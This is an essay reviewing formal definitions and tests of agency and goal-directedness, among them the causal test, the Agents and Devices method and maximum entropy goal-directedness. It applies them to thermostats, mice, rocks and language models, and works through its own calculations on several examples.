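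Later cybernetics already had the main idea of the causal test, which is to reverse the effect of an action and see whether the system changes its own rule. Ashby used it to explain how an animal could adapt through blind variation, not to distinguish agents from other things.

The homeostat would also probably fail the full 2022 procedure. If someone cut its outputs and then held a magnet past the limit, the switch would keep moving even though no setting could help. The procedure treats this response as evidence against a decision. But a rat getting electric shocks would probably also keep trying things after someone disconnected the pedal that used to stop the shocks. The procedure may be too strict for real learners, which don't know in advance that their efforts are useless.

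Ashby also noticed that what counts as the homeostat's rule depends on which parts an observer tracks. The rule appears to change if the observer watches only the magnets, but an observer who tracks every part, including the switches, sees the homeostat follow one fixed pattern, just as the automatic pilot does.

### Does adapting require a model of the world?

The homeostat tries one setting after another, so it can recover without any information about what has changed. A pilot who has to respond correctly the first time can't do this. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argued that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, object that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic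 function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial.

Richens and Everitt prove, more precisely, that an agent that makes good decisions across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Their proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not. An experimenter keeps some randomly chosen days dry and tells the agent what share of days this affects. If the agent stops taking the umbrella once that share passes 37.5%, then at that point it must rain on half of all days, and all of those days must be among the 62.5% left untouched. The chance of rain on an untouched day is therefore 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. The experimenter can work out this probability from the agent's choices without asking for it, and can recover the whole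 causal model with enough experiments of this kind.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the part of the environment that determines its utility, just as taking an umbrella does not affect the rain.
- The best policy depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent copes with all "local" changes, which alter a variable without reference to any other variable, and with random mixtures of them.
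- The agent knows which change has occurred and responds without retraining.

Even then, the result holds only for almost all environments, because in a few finely tuned cases a variable makes no difference to expected utility. The recovered model is exact if the agent is optimal, and if the agent falls slightly short, the model's errors grow roughly in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows about the change because this makes its task easier, so it would also need any knowledge it needs here if nobody told it about the change.

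These conditions explain why the homeostat is not a counterexample. It learns by trial after each change, while the theorem concerns agents that adapt without such trials. The first condition also excludes the mouse on the ice, whose choice affects its position and so its chance of getting the cheese. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to cases like this, in which actions affect the environment.

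Still, passing the causal test doesn't show that something has a full model of the world. A mouse can pass by adapting to one change, while the theorem applies only to agents that can cope with a very large set of changes. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an optimal agent that cares only about the immediate outcome doesn't need to learn how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another.

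### Language models

A language model's weights normally stay fixed during a conversation, but if a user mentions that a command that used to list files now deletes them, the model may well stop using it. So it may not deserve the same verdict as other trained policies with fixed weights. MacDermott and colleagues put language models on the highest of Dennett's levels, learning from others, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

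Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the causal definition and break it into three conditions. A system must generate actions that serve an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They call a language model's adaptation "contextual" because the model adjusts to the conversation without changing its internal parameters, and they rank it below that of a robotic gripper that updates its own parameters. They explicitly exclude the thermostat, which the 1943 definition would include, yet they cite the 1943 paper for what their definition shares with human agency.

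As with the slot-machine program, whether a language model has a fixed policy depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the rule that maps the whole conversation to the next action, the weights determine it and it never changes. If the early part of the conversation counts as learning, the policy is what the model does from then on, which can change. The second definition is more informative because an experiment can then test whether the policy changes.

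*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes such an experiment on Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychological studies. Centaur chose repeatedly between two slot machines, and at some point the payouts swapped. Its training data included a similar task, but its response to the swap was weak and varied a lot between runs. In some runs, it never moved away from the machine that had stopped paying.

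*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) used a task in which people and language models saw a made-up word, answered "left" or "right", and received either $5 or $25. The link between answers and payments reversed without warning. The paper reports that people and models behaved similarly. By contrast, *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) used a grid puzzle whose rules could change partway through. It found that some models committed too early to a guess about the rules and failed to revise it after a change.

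The most direct parallel to the reversed heater is *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), in which Toh, Majumder and colleagues gave language models 28 software tools with meaningless names. The models had to find out what each tool did by trying it. In one condition, some of the names switched to different tools between tasks, so a command that used to read a file might now do something else. Each model attempted 20 series of five tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed all 20 series with or without the switches. With the switches, Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 20 completed series to 18, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 9 to none.

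These scores measure how well the models coped, but the causal test depends only on whether their policies changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have changed its policy and still failed. The models' methods are more informative than their scores. The names moved round in a cycle, so each discovery gave a clue about which name to try next, but Toh and colleagues found that the models did not use it. They either kept testing beliefs that no longer held or tried the tools exhaustively, and giving them more time to reason mostly led to more searching. A model that searches like this does change its policy when its actions have new effects, but much like the homeostat, it does this by going through the options until one works.

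## Does the causal test improve on "Agents and Devices"?

The causal test requires someone to change the effects of a system's actions. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that needs only a record of the system's inputs and actions.

The idea behind *Agents and Devices* comes from Dennett, who also inspired the definition in *Discovering Agents*. Dennett describes several strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. Taking the physical stance means working from the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between these stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if an input-output rule describes it better, and an agent if a goal does.

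"Agents and Devices" illustrates the difference with a falling stone, a thermostat and a program that plays Go. Newton's laws explain why the stone's path is a parabola, but saying that it "wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The Go program's input-output rule is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well. The thermostat, which is purposeful by the 1943 test but not an agent by the 2022 test, is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

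### Rules against goals

An observer rarely knows which rule a device follows or which goal an agent has, so the method averages over many of each. Let *R* be the average probability that the candidate rules give to the observed behaviour, and *G* the average probability that the candidate goals give to it. Orseau and colleagues start with equal odds on device and agent. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *R*).

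If the behaviour is three times as probable under the goals as under the rules, the system is an agent with probability 3/4. Agents in this scheme take a best action with probability 1 − *ε* and some other action with probability *ε*. The basic method treats every error rate *ε* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

The candidate rules could include every computer program, with shorter programs given more weight. But one of those programs is a general-purpose planner, so any agent can be redescribed as a device by a program that is longer by a fixed amount. That amount limits how much the agent description can be favoured over the device description. Orseau and colleagues consider a different weighting that also penalises slow programs. The agent description isn't penalised for the computation its planning takes, however, so everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating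 by giving a goal that takes *ℓ* bits to describe a weight of 2 to the power −2*ℓ* instead of −*ℓ*. For a 10-bit goal, the weight falls from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. They offer this only as an example, and it is hard to see why this would be the right adjustment.

### Paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried a simpler version in a simulated grid with walls and four balloons, where a triangle moved up, down, left or right. A device's rule could depend on its last move and on what was in the square ahead, and the method learned a separate set of probabilities for each of the 24 combinations. An agent's goal was to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon.

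The table gives the negative log likelihood of each path, which is lower when a description predicts the path better. A gap of 1 means the path is about 2.7 times as probable under one description as under the other.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Roundabout route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
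| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Switching from one balloon to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the path straight to the magenta balloon, the gap of 6.85 means the moves are about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The triangle that headed for the blue balloon took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but it was still classified as an agent because that balloon was hard to reach. For the wall-following path, the paper's posterior doesn't match these likelihoods, though both clearly favour the device description.

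Some of these results depend heavily on which descriptions the method could consider. Orseau and colleagues say it is tempting to describe the wall-follower as wanting to avoid walls, but less so once we consider the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". Avoiding walls was not one of the four goals, however, so the experiment never compared the two descriptions. The path that switches balloons was classified as an agent's only because they let agents change goals on that path. Without this option, the agent description scored 92.14, and the path would have been classified as a device's. The method gave the random path a 0.92 probability of coming from a device, but both descriptions did slightly worse than giving each move a one-in-four chance, which would have scored 138.63.

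Orseau and colleagues also chose the paths themselves, in a toy world with four possible goals. The results show that the formula gives sensible answers in clear cases, but they are weak evidence that it could tell agents from devices in unfamiliar cases. The researchers left a comparison with human judgements to later work.

### A single choice

Kenton and colleagues treat this method as a form of compression, because a description that predicts behaviour well can also be used to record it in fewer bits. The first of their two objections is that when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, its description is already so short that attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it.

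The mouse on the ice shows that they are right. The following calculations, which are in neither paper, apply the 2018 formulas to the 2022 example. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right, and the mouse goes right *k* times in *T* trials. The device description has one unknown, the probability of going right, and treats all its values as equally likely. Averaging over them gives a likelihood of *k*!(*T* − *k*)!/(*T* + 1)!. The agent description also has one unknown, the error rate, and gives the same likelihood, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at 1/2 however long the experiment runs. For example, if the mouse goes right ten times out of ten, both likelihoods are 1/11.

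Now suppose the mouse can see the cheese, which is on the right for ten trials and on the left for ten, and the mouse goes to it every time. Its possible goals are to reach the cheese and to avoid it. Both score 1/21, because a mouse that wants to avoid the cheese but always makes a mistake also ends up at the cheese. The device has to learn a separate response for each position, so it scores 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. The probability that the mouse is an agent is now (1/21) / (1/21 + 1/121), or about 0.85.

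Orseau and colleagues' 2018 method can therefore recognise a very simple agent once the environment varies. Part of the causal test's advantage comes from varying the environment, and the 2018 method could use the same data.

The result depends on what varies, though. A clockwork mouse with a fixed rule to turn towards cheese would also score 0.85. To distinguish it from an agent, someone has to make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. Suppose there are ten trials for each combination of cheese position and ice, and the device's rule may depend on both. A mouse that always makes the better choice is an agent with probability 0.997. The clockwork mouse makes the better choice in only half of the 40 trials, and the odds are nearly 400 million to one that it is a device. The two tests agree on these data, but the causal test requires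 someone to collect them, while the 2018 method returns a probability for whatever data the observer has.

### The rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues' second objection is that the 2018 method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. Their example is a rock that happens to block a pipe.

The rock is a poor example because it can also be described very simply as a device that stays the same size. Suppose a rock could be small or large, and only a small one would block this pipe. After ten observations of a small rock, the device description and the goal of blocking the pipe both score 1/11, so the method favors neither. Someone then swaps in a wider pipe, which only a large rock would block, and makes ten more observations. The rock stays small, so it serves the goal only half the time, and the device description becomes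 about 32,000 times as probable.

The method does give the wrong answer if the observer allows odder goals. If the candidates are "be small" and "be large", the likelihoods are 1/21 for the agent and 1/121 for the device, the same as for the mouse that followed the cheese. The method then gives the rock a probability of 0.85 of being an agent. The agent model scores higher because a single goal accounts for the rock staying small in both pipes, whereas the device model has to fit each pipe separately.

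The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon supports the objection better than the rock does. The experimenters supplied its moves, so replaying those moves with the balloon elsewhere would have taken the triangle to the same square. The triangle on its own therefore fails the causal test, yet the 2018 method gives a probability of 0.999 that it is an agent. Orseau and colleagues could reply that their probability concerns only how best to describe the recorded moves, and that anyone who expected the triangle to reach the balloon would have been right. That is a fair defence of the method as a way to predict behaviour under the same conditions, but predicting behaviour under new conditions requires the causal test, or at least data from the experiments it calls for.

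### Relative to what?

Orseau and colleagues say their definition is relative to an observer. In the example of the mouse that followed visible cheese, the device scored 1/121 because the observer recorded the mouse's moves as left and right, which required the device to learn two rules. If the observer records the moves as "towards the cheese" and "away from the cheese", the device needs only one rule and scores 1/21. The probability of an agent then goes back to 1/2, although the mouse has behaved in the same way.

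McGregor, who co-wrote "Agents and Devices" (2018), later stopped treating the two kinds of description as competing hypotheses. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) argues that a mechanical description and one in terms of goals and beliefs are two explanations of the same behaviour. It also proves that every system has some description of the second kind, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is certain whatever a system does, then everything it does is optimal. On this view, the 2018 probability measures which description is more useful and can't reveal whether a system is really an agent. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also don't compare the two descriptions. They check whether a system's internal workings are consistent with holding beliefs about a partly hidden situation and acting optimally on them.

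The causal test does not use priors over goals, but its result depends on the frame, meaning which variables the modeller chooses. Kenton and colleagues show this with a thermometer, where the possible variables are the blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct.

- A modeller who includes all three finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the temperature scale changed. The blueprint is a decision, correctness is its utility, and the thermometer is neither.
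- A modeller who leaves out the blueprint finds that a change of scale would lead to a different thermometer, so the thermometer is now the decision.
- A modeller who leaves out correctness finds that the designer chooses the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer, which makes the thermometer the utility.

These models don't contradict one another. The thermometer's mechanism in the first model is how a blueprint determines a thermometer, and in the second it is what kind of thermometer gets made. All three modellers would predict the same result for any experiment they could all describe. This is an advantage over the 2018 method, in which two observers with the same variables and data can still disagree because they started with different priors.

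Each of the thermometer models contains at least one agent. In the forum discussion of their paper, Kenton and colleagues said they expected this to hold generally, so that merging variables could change the number of agents and the labels but not whether there was an agent at all. They had no results to support this. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes a related case in which the agent does disappear. A mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes there. The 2022 algorithms find an agent if the modeller labels some of the variables as mechanisms, but not if the modeller treats them all as ordinary variables. MacDermott and colleagues consider the two models essentially the same.

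Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of agency has this problem. Following earlier philosophers, they say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to that goal. They then argue that each condition depends on a choice:

- The boundary around a person using a stick can include the stick or leave it out.
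- Whether something is the source of its actions depends on the variables in the causal model. Here they rely on Kenton and colleagues.
- A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having that as its goal, unless some further principle excludes such goals.
- A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adapting, and isn't if the policy itself has to change.

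Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. The argument does establish that nobody can apply a test of agency without making such choices. Their claim that the choices are arbitrary is less convincing, because some are better than others. They themselves suggest that people could choose frames by how well the frames predict and explain. Another standard, from Jørgensen and colleagues, is that a simplified model must match the detailed one under interventions.

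Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, object to both approaches for a different reason. They place Kenton and colleagues among those who interpret agents from outside, and argue that predicting behaviour this way doesn't explain what inside a system starts an action. This is partly unfair to the causal test, which looks for causes. But the test treats the policy as a single variable, so it can show that a mouse adapts but not how.

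### Measuring degrees

MacDermott's team, which includes two people who worked on *Discovering Agents*, combines parts of both approaches in a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A variable in a causal model scores high if assuming that it optimises some utility predicts its behaviour much better than random guessing does. Because agents can be incompetent, MEG covers every level of success that a policy could reach. For each level, it takes the most random policy that reaches that level, then uses whichever of these policies best predicts the behaviour.

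If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives it an 80% chance of doing so, which has an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice. A mouse that always goes away from it has the same MEG, because consistent failure raises MEG as much as consistent success.

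MEG keeps the 2018 idea that a goal is worth attributing if it predicts behaviour. It takes two things from the causal approach: the causal model and the principle that nothing can be directed towards an outcome it can't affect. The score for such an outcome is always zero. MEG drops the rival device description and, in its present form, doesn't require interventions on the environment.

As a result, MEG answers Kenton and colleagues' first objection but is more vulnerable to the second. A single two-way choice can now get a full score, but so can the rock in the pipe. If the modeller treats the rock's size as the decision and blocking the water as the utility, the rock always has the size that blocks the pipe, so it gets the full score of 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has this weakness because it only measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the conditions observed.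 They suggest that adding interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from those that merely fit the observed behaviour.

The experiments used a small simulated grid with a cliff. A policy's score fell towards zero as it became more random. For optimal policies, making the task easier by widening the target from one square to three lowered the score for the intended goal from 37.8 to 16.8, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. When the algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36, since the policies were still heading for the nearest target squares.

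Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches for cheese in a grid that contains none. Every policy does equally well at finding cheese there, so MEG gives the mouse zero, just as it would if the mouse were wandering about. The 1943 definition has the same difficulty with Perry's missing pin. The causal test handles this case better, because someone could put cheese in the grid, let the mouse learn where the cheese tends to be, and see whether its policy changes.

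Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what exactly a mouse wants when it goes to the cheese. It might want that piece or any piece, to eat it now or to keep it for later. MEG can search for the goal that fits best, but only among goals about variables the modeller has chosen. They doubt that anyone could define goals precisely enough to tell such cases apart outside toy examples. Yet experiments can answer many of their questions one at a time, though never all of them. For example, an experimenter could replace the cheese with another piece to see if the mouse still goes for it.

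In another example, two mice each react to what they expect the other to do. MEG assumes a single agent in an environment that doesn't respond strategically, and methods that handle several agents quickly require too much computation. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score measures the fit between a system and someone's model of it. They agree on this with Orseau and colleagues, whose probability is also relative to an observer.

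Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given their weights could not tell better than chance which task each had learned. This evidence is limited because the method they were criticising reads a network's internal activity, not its weights. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes the opposite view and looks for representations of goals inside language models. It accepts that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, which language models are unlikely to do.

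Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put agents in realistic simulations and watch how their behaviour changes under different constraints. This also involves varying the environment, but unlike the causal test, it isn't meant to identify which systems are agents.
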